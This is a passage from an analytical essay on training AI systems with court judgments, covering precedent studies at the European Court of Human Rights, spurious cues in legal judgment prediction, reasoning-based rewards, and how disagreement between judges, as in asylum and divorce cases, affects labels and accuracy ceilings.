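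In *What About the Precedent* (2021), Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues tested the two views on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court has no formal doctrine of precedent but generally follows its earlier decisions, and its judgments put facts and legal arguments in separate sections. For each case, the team tried to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found violated.

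Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let O be the outcome of a new case and F its facts. Let A be the arguments and outcomes of the earlier cases it cites, and G the facts and outcomes of those same cases. If U stands for the uncertainty that remains, the two quantities to compare are

U(O | F) − U(O | F, A) and U(O | F) − U(O | F, G).

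The first is how much information the precedents' arguments add to the new case's own facts, and the second is how much the precedents' facts add. Both are measured in nats. A fair coin toss has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and an event that is certain has none. Nobody can observe U directly, so the team estimated it by training language models to predict outcomes and averaging −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the court's decision.

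They used 9,585 judgments that cited at least one other judgment in the collection, and held back 982 for the test.

| What the model read | Remaining uncertainty (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | |
| Those facts, plus precedents' facts and outcomes | 2.81 | 0.18 (6%) |
| Those facts, plus precedents' arguments and outcomes | 2.68 | 0.31 (10%) |

The abstract gives the last reduction as 0.38, but the subtraction gives 0.31. Using 0.31, the arguments conveyed about 70% more information than the facts, although neither helped much. Models typically gave the exact set of violations a probability of about 5% with no precedents, 6% with the precedents' facts and 7% with their arguments.

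The pattern reversed for some articles. Under the right to life, precedents' facts removed 22% of the uncertainty and their arguments 15%, whereas under the ban on torture the arguments removed 17% and the facts 10%. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges have not found a workable test for the vaguer articles and so compare facts instead. This would matter for reasonable care, which is at least as vague. But the article-by-article figures rest on few cases, and some estimates are negative, which the true values cannot be.

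The overall result is also limited because the models could read only 512 tokens of precedent, roughly a page, although the average judgment cited nearly ten others in the collection. The judges also chose those citations while deciding the new case, so the list may have revealed something about the outcome. Most importantly for training, the team gave the models reasons only as input and trained every model on outcomes, so the experiment does not show what happens when developers train a model to reason as judges do.

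### Right answers from the wrong facts

A model trained only on outcomes can predict them well using details that no lawyer would rely on. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained models on the facts sections of about 11,000 cases to predict whether the court had found a violation. Their baseline model scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that counts violations and non-violations equally. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test documents, its score fell to 51.

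The cause was how earlier researchers had built the dataset. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them for reasons such as a missed deadline without considering whether anyone's rights had been violated. The dataset labelled them as non-violations. In these documents the facts come near the beginning, so their paragraphs have low numbers, and the model had learned to use those numbers to predict outcomes. Single words also skewed predictions. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a violation case could reverse the prediction, because the word appears in a stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer.

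The team then compared the models with a specialist in the court's case law, who marked the paragraphs that mattered in 50 cases. If she had marked five paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the five that most influenced the model and counted how many she had also marked. In the test cases, the baseline matched her choices 30% of the time, compared with 28% expected from picking paragraphs at random.

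They next trained a model to ignore the country involved, the length of the document, and words that the specialist considered irrelevant. The paragraphs it relied on matched the specialist's 34% of the time. On three related tasks, similar models matched 45% or 46% of the time, compared with 37% for random picking. The corrected model was almost exactly as accurate as the baseline, so accuracy alone would not have shown which model relied more on relevant facts. Only one specialist marked the paragraphs, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed with her.

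Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases marked as non-violations in the older dataset were labelled correctly. They built a cleaner dataset, trained a model that scored 77 out of 100, and used two automatic methods to extract the pieces of text behind its predictions. A lawyer then read only those pieces for ten cases in which the court had found a violation. The pieces neither supported that finding nor were sufficient for it in nine of the ten cases with one method, and in seven with the other.

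Many of the pieces were fragments, such as part of a date or a clause without a verb. The extraction methods may therefore be partly responsible, because a model may have used a whole sentence when the method returned only three words of it. Ten cases is also a very small sample. Still, both studies indicate that a good score on outcomes is weak evidence that a model has learned what judges care about.

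### Training on reasons as well as outcomes

One response is to reward a model for how it reaches an answer. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It used a language model to convert 24,406 South Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. The top of each tree shows what the plaintiff asked for and the court's final order. The levels below show the questions the court had to answer to reach that order, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. In a suit over life insurance, for example, the order depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends partly on whether the cause was external or an existing illness.

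A model reads the facts and the claim, writes out its reasoning, and predicts the order. It gets 5 points for the right order. The other 5 points depend on the N issues below the top: 2/N for each one it raises, and a further 3/N if it also reaches the court's conclusion. In a case with six issues, a model that predicts the right order, raises four issues and gets three of them right scores

5 + 4 × (2/6) + 3 × (3/6) = 7.83.

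It would score 2.83 with the wrong order. Two groups of lawyers who independently applied the scheme to 44 answers agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models applied the scheme more leniently than the lawyers did.

The team then trained two versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for predicting the right order, and the other was rewarded with the full score, which also covered the issues. On 300 test cases, scored by a different model from the one used in training, the untrained model averaged 4.02 points out of 10, the version trained on orders 4.31, and the version trained on orders and issues 4.77. An untrained model with nearly seven times as many parameters averaged 4.82.

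Half the points are for issues, so the version trained on issues had an advantage in the total score. But it also predicted more final orders correctly than the version trained only on final orders. This is the best evidence that models can learn something from judges' reasons that they don't learn from outcomes, though it comes from a single training run of each version. One drawback was that the model raised fewer issues after training. Lee and colleagues think it learned to stick to the questions it could answer safely.

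The choice of cases is a bigger limitation for legal standards. The team wanted judgments in which the law dictates the result, so they removed any that mentioned damages, compensation for pain and suffering, or a percentage of negligence. This filter would have excluded Korean equivalents of the spill cases.

Chinese researchers have tried something similar for criminal cases. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models to work in four steps: extract the facts, find the relevant statute, determine the charge and predict the sentence. They first fine-tuned the models on about 240,000 cases with the steps written out, then used reinforcement learning on about 9,700 more. Three-quarters of the reward was for format and matching the court's statute, charge and sentence. The rest was for including every step and keeping the steps consistent with each other. The table gives results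 for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Charge score | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the four steps | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Fine-tuning, then a standard form of reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning, then the full method | 0.921 | 0.536 |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| Full method without the reward for including every step | 0.909 | 0.512 |

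The sentence score is 1 for an exact match and falls as the relative error grows. A model that missed every sentence by about 21% would score 0.536, and one that missed by about 24% would score 0.481. Rewarding consistency therefore helped, mostly with sentences, but the model kept most of its advantage on charges without that reward.

These figures are not evidence for the value of judges' reasons. A larger language model that already knew the correct answers wrote the four-step explanations. The consistency reward came from statistics about past cases, such as whether a sentence was typical for the charge, and a typical sentence may not be justified. Kang and colleagues call the rewards proxies and report that they correlated fairly well, between 0.64 and 0.72, with the ratings of three legal experts.

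Others have varied the reward. *LegalΔ* (2025) bases it on how much a model's written reasoning adds to the answer it would have given directly. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, that method scored 0.881 on charges, between the standard method and their own. *LegalOne* (2026) allows for judges' discretion by giving full credit for any sentence or fine within 10% of the court's figure and none outside that range. Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues' *ReGal* (2025) used reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI model on Indian cases, but did worse than ordinary supervised training at predicting and explaining judgments.

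### Reasons written to fit the result

Training on judges' reasons makes most sense if those reasons influenced the decision. The American legal realists, a group of lawyers and judges of the 1920s and 1930s, doubted that they did. They argued that a judge often has a hunch about who ought to win and then looks for law to support it. If they were right, a model trained on opinions would learn to write respectable justifications but learn little about what decides cases.

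Judges also choose which facts to report. Suppose an aisle was inspected at 2:00 and a shopper fell there at 2:10. A judge who favours the store can write that a manager had inspected the aisle only ten minutes before the fall. A judge who favours the shopper can write that nobody checked a busy aisle for ten minutes. Both sentences could be true, but training a model on either would make the result easier to predict than it was before the judge ruled.

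Some evidence of this comes from the European Court of Human Rights, where staff draft the facts while a case is under way but finalize them only after the judges have decided. The specialist who worked with Santosh and colleagues observed that the court may emphasize the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation and their efforts when it finds none. It may also mention particular facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or differs from it. Lee and colleagues' Korean data may have the same weakness, because their program collected facts from the entire judgment, including the part where the court explained its conclusions.

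The best reply is that later courts have to work with the published reasons, whatever motivated them. After *Peterson*, a federal trial judge in Illinois could not end a case just because the spill was ten minutes old, even if Posner had simply disliked Wal-Mart. A store manager who wants to avoid liability needs to know what the next judge will do, and that judge will start from the opinion. Publishing reasons also puts some pressure on the judge who writes them, since every other store can use an argument invented to help one.

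This answers the realists only where the reasons bind. Dicta and unpublished rulings don't bind, and even a binding opinion leaves later judges some discretion. As Valvoda and colleagues note, judges who dislike a precedent seldom overrule it and are more likely to say that its facts were different. If many judges did this for reasons they never wrote down, a model trained on opinions would forecast decisions badly. A developer might accept poor forecasts, because an AI system that acts for people should follow the law as courts state it and need not imitate a judge's hunches.

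Judges select which facts to include in their opinions, and no legal doctrine requires anyone to treat a judge's summary as a fair account of what happened in a shop. An AI system in a real store has to act on facts that nobody has selected. Where the parties' filings are available, a developer could use them to describe the situation instead, since each side has a motive to include what the other leaves out.

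Legal realists accused judges of deciding a case first and then writing reasons to justify the result. Explanations like those in Kang and colleagues' training data are open to the same criticism, because the model knows the verdict before it writes the reasons. Unlike a judge's reasons, the model's explanations will never bind a later court.

### Reasoning from lists of factors

Researchers were extracting reasons from cases decades before language models existed. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade secrets cases, in which one company accuses another of taking confidential information. HYPO compared cases along dimensions, which *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes as aspects of a case that might affect the outcome. One dimension was how far the plaintiff had disclosed its secret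 to outsiders. A few disclosures made no difference, but beyond a certain point they favoured the defendant.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven developed a successor, CATO, in the 1990s to teach law students. It simplified dimensions into factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts thirteen for each side. For example, it favours the plaintiff if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee to change jobs, and it favours the defendant if the plaintiff revealed the information while negotiating with the defendant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which uses CATO's framework to test language models, lists a rationale for each factor. For disclosure in negotiations, the rationale is that the plaintiff gave its property away.

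Later researchers used factors to define when a precedent settles a new case. Suppose a plaintiff won a past case with a set of factors P in their favour and a set D against them. A new case has sets P′ and D′. The precedent requires the new plaintiff to win if P′ contains everything in P and D′ contains nothing outside D, because the new case is then at least as strong for the plaintiff in every respect. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) states part of this idea, that removing a factor that favoured the loser should not change the result.

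The same method would work for spills. Suppose a developer records two factors for the store in *Reid*, a recent inspection and few customers, and none for the shopper. The store should then win any later case with both of those factors and none for the shopper. If an employee in the later case had seen the spill and walked on, the shopper would have a factor that was absent in *Reid*, and *Reid* would not settle the case.

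If the inspection was recent but the store was moderately busy, the precedent would not settle the case either. The store's lawyer would cite *Reid* for the recent inspection, and the shopper's lawyer would distinguish it because of the crowd. The store's lawyer might answer that non-slip flooring made up for the crowd. CATO could make this last kind of argument because it grouped its factors in a hierarchy, which let it substitute one factor for another that served the same purpose.

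Factors are a compromise between outcomes and full reasons. They preserve which facts mattered and in whose favour, and the developer can check every step. But somebody has to draw up the list, and it will leave out any argument that nobody foresaw. People also had to read each case to decide which factors were present, though language models could now do much of that reading. Valvoda and colleagues say that the early rule-based systems came close to human performance by the early 2000s but were too brittle to keep up with changes in the law, and never reached commercial use. A developer might also use a factor list for negligence to test a trained model. In a shopper's claim against a store, for example, adding a factor in the shopper's favour should never improve the store's predicted chances.

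### Cases that a model consults

HYPO and CATO looked up cases in a stored collection. Developers can likewise have a language model look up relevant precedents when a question arises, rather than rely on what it learned in training.

Some of this work uses cases that do not come from courts. *Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) describes how domain experts, members of the public and language models can together assemble cases that represent a community's values, for AI systems to use alongside written principles. OpenAI funded the project through a grant programme on democratic input to AI. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, traces the idea to common law reasoning and especially to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of argument by analogy. He finds the approach attractive because a detailed example guides a system more precisely than a general principle does, and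 because people can agree about a case without first agreeing on the principle behind it.

Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2023) divides the process of deciding a case into three steps: finding past cases that may be relevant, choosing which to treat as precedents, and using those precedents to decide the new case. In one version people make the choices with an interactive tool, and in the other a language model makes them by following a series of prompts.

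The first step is hard when the collection is large and the only query is a set of facts. Lee and colleagues tested it in their Korean experiment by giving models ten statutes or precedents that a search program had picked. A keyword search found only about 4% of the sources the court had cited, but the models' scores still rose by about 0.4 points, perhaps because any legal text prompted them to reason more like lawyers. When the researchers supplied the sources the court had cited, scores rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points, so better search would help a good deal.

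If a system consults cases instead of training on them, a developer can quickly delete an overruled decision, and a user can read the precedent the system relied on. But a model can read a case and ignore it, or cite it for something it doesn't support, whereas Nay wants court decisions to shape what a system is inclined to do. In the Korean experiment, training on issues made the small model's conclusions more accurate but led it to raise fewer questions. Looking up the law improved both, though it improved accuracy less than training did. A developer could train a model on judges' reasons and then give it current cases to consult, which might lead it to raise some of the questions that training had taught it to avoid.

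## Disagreement between judges as label noise

Two judges who consult the same precedents can still decide the same case differently. If one judge would find a store careless and another in the same courthouse would not, the label in the training data depends partly on which judge heard the case. Such disagreement is a source of label noise, which is variation in labels that does not reflect differences between the cases.

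### Why two labels differ

One court may find a store careless for leaving a spill on the floor for fifteen minutes, while another court excuses a different store for the same delay. If other facts differed, as they did in *Peterson* and *Reid*, the disagreement isn't noise, because the model is supposed to learn which facts change the answer. It will look like noise, though, if the descriptions don't mention that one store was crowded.

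Judges may also disagree because courts in different states or countries don't all apply the same legal test. A developer can account for this by recording the court with each label.

One judge may have made a mistake, such as overlooking an inspection log or misreading a precedent. This is noise in the ordinary sense. Appeals correct some mistakes, but many losing parties never appeal.

Or both judges may have understood the facts and the law and still disagreed about whether fifteen minutes is too long. Calling that disagreement noise assumes that the question has a single right answer, which legal philosophers dispute. Either way, the disagreement shows the developer that the standard is unclear on those facts.

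Researchers can't tell from an ordinary collection of opinions how much of the disagreement each explanation accounts for, because no two cases are alike. They have learned more from courts that assign cases to judges at random and from courts where several judges vote on the same case.

### Asylum cases and the luck of the draw

If a court assigns cases at random, each judge receives a similar mix over time, so large differences in how often judges rule for one side must come from the judges. In *Randomization in Adjudication*, Samaha (2009) describes random assignment as a continuing natural experiment on judges, though he accepts that it also makes case outcomes partly random.

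The best-known study of this kind, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), is about asylum in the United States. Applicants must show a "well-founded fear of persecution", an open-ended standard like reasonable care. Administrators in each immigration court assign cases to judges to even out the workload, without regard to the merits. The study used the courts' records from January 2000 to August 2004 to compare judges in the same court who had each decided at least 50 cases from the same country.

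| Court | Applicants' country | Lowest rate of granting asylum | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Colombia | 5% | 88% |
| New York | Albania | 5% | 96% |
| Los Angeles | China | 9% | 81% |
| San Francisco | India | 3% | 84% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases, and with that many cases chance would typically move a judge's rate by less than five percentage points.

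Comparisons between courts are weaker evidence, because different cities may attract different applicants. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando, and some of that gap could reflect differences in the strength of their claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also warn that a judge whose rate is far from the average is not necessarily wrong, and may be the one who decides cases fairly.

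### How often the judges would disagree

A gap between two judges' rates shows that they would disagree about some cases, but not how many. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree about every case or about none. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out the limits. If two judges would grant shares p₁ and p₂ of the same cases, the proportion on which they disagree is at least

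|p₁ − p₂|

and at most the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 2 − p₁ − p₂.

The rates at which two judges vote for one side set only wide limits on how often they disagree. The justices of the US Supreme Court all vote on the same cases, so we can count their disagreements directly. Between 2000 and 2009, Justice Ginsburg voted for the liberal side 62% of the time and Justice Thomas 29%. Based on those two figures alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

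In the conference draft of his article, Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about a randomly chosen case between 28.8% and 51.7% of the time. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals because applicants gave up more often when they were assigned a strict judge, so excluding those claims would have hidden part of the judge's influence.

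Disagreement is not the same as error. If a court's two judges decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way, adding a third who decides every case correctly makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

Fischman therefore separated error from indeterminacy. He calls a case indeterminate if the law permits either result, and a decision erroneous if the law required the opposite one. In his example, seven imaginary judges rule for the claimant in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. If every case has one right answer, the judges' average error rate is at least 12.9%. It is that low only if the middle judge, at 30%, is always right and the others are wrong only as often as their rates differ from 30%. If instead no judge is ever wrong, at least half the cases must be indeterminate, because the judges at 10% and 60% would disagree about at least that many.

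For the New York judges, he found that at least 20% of the decisions were wrong if every case has one right answer. If none of the decisions was wrong, at least 84% of the cases were indeterminate. That figure is slightly lower than the 87-point gap between the extreme judges, presumably because it allows for chance in their rates. Combinations in between are also possible. For example, if 20% of the cases were indeterminate, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The data can't show which combination is true.

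### From asylum to reasonable care

Studies of criminal sentencing have found smaller differences. Anderson, Kling and Stith found in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, before the federal sentencing guidelines. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that judges in felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, differed significantly in how often they sent people to prison but not in how long the sentences were, so the amount of disagreement evidently depends on the question.

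The amount of disagreement varies even within the asylum system. Officers in regional asylum offices decide many claims before a judge sees them. In one office, which granted 72% of Ethiopian claims, every officer's grant rate for those claims was between half and one and a half times that average. No officer could exceed the upper limit of 108%, which made the range easier to stay within, but an officer could still have fallen below 36%, and none did. In another office, officers' grant rates for Indian claims ranged from 3% to 88%.

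There are reasons to expect judges to disagree less about reasonable care than about asylum. Asylum cases often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant's account of events abroad. About a third of applicants in immigration court have no lawyer, and the federal rules of evidence don't apply there. Judges who rule on a spill case before trial aren't supposed to decide which witness to believe, and they can compare the facts with those of earlier spill cases.

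Settlement has the opposite effect, because it leaves judges with a disproportionate share of close cases. Fischman notes that this could raise disagreement to its upper limit even among judges who would rank all disputes in the same order.

The asylum studies show that disagreement over an open-ended standard can be very large, but they don't show how often judges disagree about negligence. A similar study of negligence would need many judges who each decided dozens of randomly assigned cases without a jury, and federal judges hold too few such trials. Researchers could instead send the same written case to many judges and measure directly how often they disagree, but the judges would hear no argument from lawyers, write no opinion and face no real parties.

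### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement between judges limits how well any model can score when tested on their decisions. Suppose each yes-or-no question has a majority answer, the one most judges would give, and each judge independently departs from it 10% of the time. Two judges then agree 82% of the time, because both give the majority answer in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both depart from it in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts the majority answer would score only 90% on average against the decisions of single judges, because the other 10% of those decisions depart from the majority answer.

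| How often each judge departs from the majority answer | How often two judges agree | Score of a perfect predictor of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |

An imperfect model is also better than its score suggests. If e is the judges' rate of departure and m is the model's score, the model gives the majority answer in a proportion

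(m − e) / (1 − 2e)

of cases, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the judges' departures. With e at 10%, a score of 74% means that the model gives the majority answer 80% of the time.

A score clearly above the ceiling should worry a developer, because the model may have picked up wording that reveals the result, as in the descriptions of M&T Bank's conduct, or worked out which judge wrote the opinion.

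The accuracy ceiling is difficult to estimate because judges depart from the majority more often in some cases than in others. Suppose they depart 1% of the time in clear cases, which are 80% of the total, and 46% of the time in close ones. The average departure rate is 10%, so the ceiling is 90%, and two judges agree about 88% of the time. A developer who saw the 88% figure and assumed that judges depart at the same rate in every case would calculate a ceiling of about 94%.

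Fischman's minimum error rate gives a ceiling on accuracy without that assumption. A model that isn't told which judge has a case must give the same answer whoever the judge is, and Fischman calculates that any such set of answers would conflict with at least 20% of the New York decisions. No such model could have scored much above 80% on those cases, however well it applied asylum law.

Label noise does less damage in training than in testing. If judges depart from the majority answer at random, a model that sees enough similar cases can still learn that answer. Mistakes that most judges share don't cancel out, and testing the model against the same judges' decisions won't reveal them.

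### Training on divided judges

The simplest method is to label each case with the answer that most judges gave. Mautner gives a legal argument for it in *Luck in the Courts*. He thinks the main way to reduce the role of luck is to make each decision resemble the one that the majority of the system's judges would have reached together. A developer who uses majority labels assumes that the minority's view isn't worth learning, and the labels make a 4–3 decision look as certain as a unanimous one. The method also requires several judges' answers for each case. Trial judges sit alone, so a developer would have to ask other judges how they would decide the case or group similar cases, which requires a judgement about which cases are similar.

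Soft labels keep the division. Let s be the share of judges who found the conduct careless and q the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q).

If a model is trained with cross-entropy loss on the share of judges who voted for an outcome (s), the loss is smallest when the model's probability for that outcome (q) equals s. After a 5–2 vote against a store, s is 0.71. The loss is 0.60 if the model gives that outcome a 71% probability and 1.32 if it gives 99%, so training discourages the model from being nearly certain when the judges were divided. If the label were only the majority's decision, s would be 1 and the loss would keep falling as q approached 100%.

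A developer who uses soft labels assumes that the judges who voted are typical of other judges and that their votes reflect what they thought. Judges on a panel discuss the case before voting, and Fischman points out that they may be under strong pressure to agree. A unanimous vote can therefore conceal doubts. If panels aren't available, the developer can use single decisions from randomly assigned judges. As with jury verdicts, training on these decisions with the ordinary loss gives the same result as soft labels but takes more cases.

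A third method models the judges themselves. In a simple version, the log odds that judge j finds a store careless are

f(x) + bⱼ,

where f(x) depends on the facts and bⱼ measures the judge's severity. This uses information that the other methods discard. An asylum grant from the New York judge who granted 2% of claims says more about the strength of the claim than a grant from the judge who granted 89%.

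The formula assumes that judges rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Fischman considers that implausible across all of a court's cases but closer to the truth within one area of law. Estimating bⱼ also takes many decisions by each judge. Developers with less data might model groups of judges instead. *Explaining the Judges’ Decisions Criteria*, a study of 769 decisions from a São Paulo court, found that judges cluster by how they sentence.

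Once the model has estimated each judge's severity, the developer has to decide whose severity an AI system should adopt. A lawyer who knows which judge has the case would use the estimate for that judge. A store deciding how often to inspect its floors doesn't know who will hear a future lawsuit, so the developer would probably choose the middle judge, which is close to using a majority label again.

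The last option is to let the model abstain, for example when q is between 30% and 70%, and pass the question to a person. This works only if the model is uncertain about the same cases that divide judges. Abstaining also suits a system that gives advice better than one that has to act, because the latter may have no safe default. A cleaning robot that can't tell whether a spill needs attention can mop it up anyway, but a trustee who must favour one of two beneficiaries has no safe choice.

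### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many of its judges voted each way on each alleged violation. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) used a program to extract the votes from about 11,000 judgments, which contained 17,604 alleged violations of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges split on only about 7% of these alleged violations. Cases that well-established case law doesn't settle normally go to a group of seven judges, and in about 60% of these groups' split votes, one judge disagreed with the other six.

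The team trained a small BERT-type language model on cases up to 2016 to predict whether the court had found a violation, and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. They scored it out of 100 on a measure that weights the articles equally.

| | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged violations in the test | 1,463 | 112 |
| Score with majority labels | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Score with soft labels | 67.3 | 46.2 |
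| Average gap between the model's probability and the judges' votes, majority labels | 25.1 points | 41.0 points |
| The same gap, soft labels | 24.7 points | 40.7 points |

Split cases were harder for the model, as they were for the judges. On average, it did slightly worse on them than a copy trained without any facts, which had learned only how often the court finds violations. But within the split cases, how hard a case was for the model had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07). A system that abstained when this model was uncertain would often have abstained on the wrong cases.

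Soft labels hardly brought the model's probabilities closer to the votes, and they lowered its score on split cases. The 41-point gap between its probabilities and the votes is worse than a model would get by answering 50% to every question, which would never be more than 36 points away from a split vote of seven judges.

Xu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This cut the gap on split votes to 28 points, but the constant was so large that it pushed nearly every probability towards 50%, and the gap on unanimous votes grew from 25 points to 37.

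These results are too limited to show that soft labels are useless, because fewer than one label in ten reflected any disagreement and the test set had only 112 split votes. On a separate set of 135 split votes from 2016 and 2017, soft labels raised the score slightly and narrowed the gap from 41 points to 35. The researchers suggest that questions that divided the judges in the training years may have become settled law by the test years. They did not test large language models.

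They also looked for the causes of disagreement. Votes were slightly more divided when the defendant was a country with a strong reputation for democracy, and more divided when the court regarded the applicant as vulnerable, a term it has not defined. The evidence on vulnerability is weaker than reported, because a test statistic of −1.89 would normally give a p-value near 0.06, not the 0.006 they print. Votes were slightly less divided in the cases that the court later listed as its most important. The team had expected the opposite, and their legal experts suggested that the court prefers to promote decisions its judges agree on.

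Lone dissents are often not random. Earlier research found that the judge from the accused country is more likely than other judges to dissent when the court finds a violation. A soft label would treat that vote as a one-in-seven doubt about the result, although it may reflect the judge's connection to the country more than the strength of the case. Recording who dissented would let a developer correct for this. Theodore Ruger and colleagues modeled individual US Supreme Court justices in 2004, but Xu and colleagues didn't model individual judges in Strasbourg. Those judges serve limited terms, sit in changing groups and come from 46 countries whose politics don't fit on a single liberal-to-conservative scale.

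### Dividing property after a divorce

Developers had to deal with disagreement between judges long before they had language models. In 1991 a judge of the Family Court of Australia asked researchers in Melbourne for a program that would model how the court divides a couple's property on divorce. The researchers hesitated because the statute gives judges so much discretion. It lists factors to consider, including each spouse's contributions and future needs, but does not set their weights. Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997), in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, call it a "shopping list" and report that different judges reach different conclusions on the same facts because they weight the factors differently.

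Their program, Split Up, used hand-written rules to work out which property the court could divide. To predict the percentage each spouse would get, it used neural networks, which learned the weights from 103 past judgments. Because that is very little data for the 94 variables that family lawyers had identified as relevant, the team arranged the variables in a hierarchy of 35 smaller questions, such as which spouse had contributed more, and each answer fed into the next question. They used networks for 20 of the questions and rules for the other 15, according to Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*. They left out landmark cases, which change the law, and used ordinary ones, which show how judges apply it.

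Judges had often divided the property differently on the same or very similar facts. Researchers in most fields would attribute such contradictions to recording errors, but Stranieri and Zeleznikow expected some because the law lets judges weigh factors in their own way. They kept most of the contradictory cases, since a small proportion of noisy examples doesn't much affect a neural network, and removed the cases that family law experts thought the judge had got wrong.

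This treatment matches the distinction between error and reasonable disagreement, but an expert who removes a decision as wrong replaces the court's authority with their own. If experts tend to call unusual results mistakes, removing those decisions also makes judges look more consistent than they are. Experts would do better to look for a specific mistake, such as a wrong figure for the value of the house, than to judge by the result.

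Because the output was a percentage, the team could also allow for disagreement between judges when measuring accuracy. They treated a prediction within 5% of the judge's figure as a minor error and one that was 20% away as a real mistake, but admitted that any cut-off is subjective. About 3% of predictions from the network that predicted the final split were off by at least three steps on a 13-step scale, although the team stopped training once large errors became that rare. They also compared the program with eight lawyers on three cases. Its answers sometimes differed considerably from the lawyers', which the team attributed mostly to the small number of training cases.

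Whether someone took reasonable care is usually a yes-or-no question, so a developer can't allow a margin of a few points. A margin would suit cases in which a court divides the blame, as when Judge Learned Hand made the barge owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Most of the judgments came from Melbourne judges in 1993, and users commented that the program reflected Melbourne's thinking more than that of more conservative states. Staff on a later court project on the same subject worried that asset divisions from ten or twenty years ago might no longer be relevant (iTnews, *Fed Court turns to AI to predict asset split after relationship breakdown*). Zeleznikow (2023) repeats his earlier view that a representative data set without contradictions is possible in medicine but far more difficult to build in law.

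### Whether a hard case has a right answer

Stranieri and Zeleznikow could decide which contradictions to remove only because they thought some judgments were wrong and others merely different. Legal philosophers disagree about whether judgments can differ without one of them being wrong. In Fischman's account of the debate, Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, although judges don't always find it. H.L.A. Hart thought the law is clear in most cases but leaves some open, and that judges have discretion in those. Some sceptics go further and treat law as a prediction of what courts will do. On that view, a court can't make a legal error.

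Suppose Dworkin is right. Each vote is then evidence about a single correct answer, and the loss should allow for judges who miss it. If q is now the probability that the conduct really was careless, and each judge errs at a rate e, the probability that a judge finds it careless is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

Training would use this expression in place of q in the ordinary loss. The evidence from several votes on one case then accumulates quickly. The table assumes that judges err independently and that both answers were equally likely before the vote.

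| Vote that the store was careless | Soft label | Probability that it was careless, if each judge errs 10% of the time | The same, if each errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 57% | 90% | 70% |
| 5–2 | 71% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 7–0 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

On this view, a 5–2 vote should leave the model almost certain that the majority is right, whereas a soft label trains it to give the majority's answer a probability of 71%. The assumption that judges err independently exaggerates the difference, because judges discuss cases and learn from the same precedents. Judges also err more in hard cases. If each of the seven were wrong 45% of the time, a 5–2 vote would justify only about 65% confidence. On Dworkin's view, a dissenter may be right, so a developer would have reason to look at the arguments on each side as well as count the votes.

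If Hart is right, a judge makes no mistake by deciding an open case either way, so the loss shouldn't penalize the model for leaning either way. The developer would train normally on the clear cases and set the loss to zero on the open ones. But somebody has to decide which cases are open, and a close vote is only a rough guide. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence that a case is clear. Fischman cites the argument that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges determines what the law is, so they can't nearly all be wrong.

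The sceptics consider the soft label the right training target, because they think there is nothing to know beyond the share of judges on each side.

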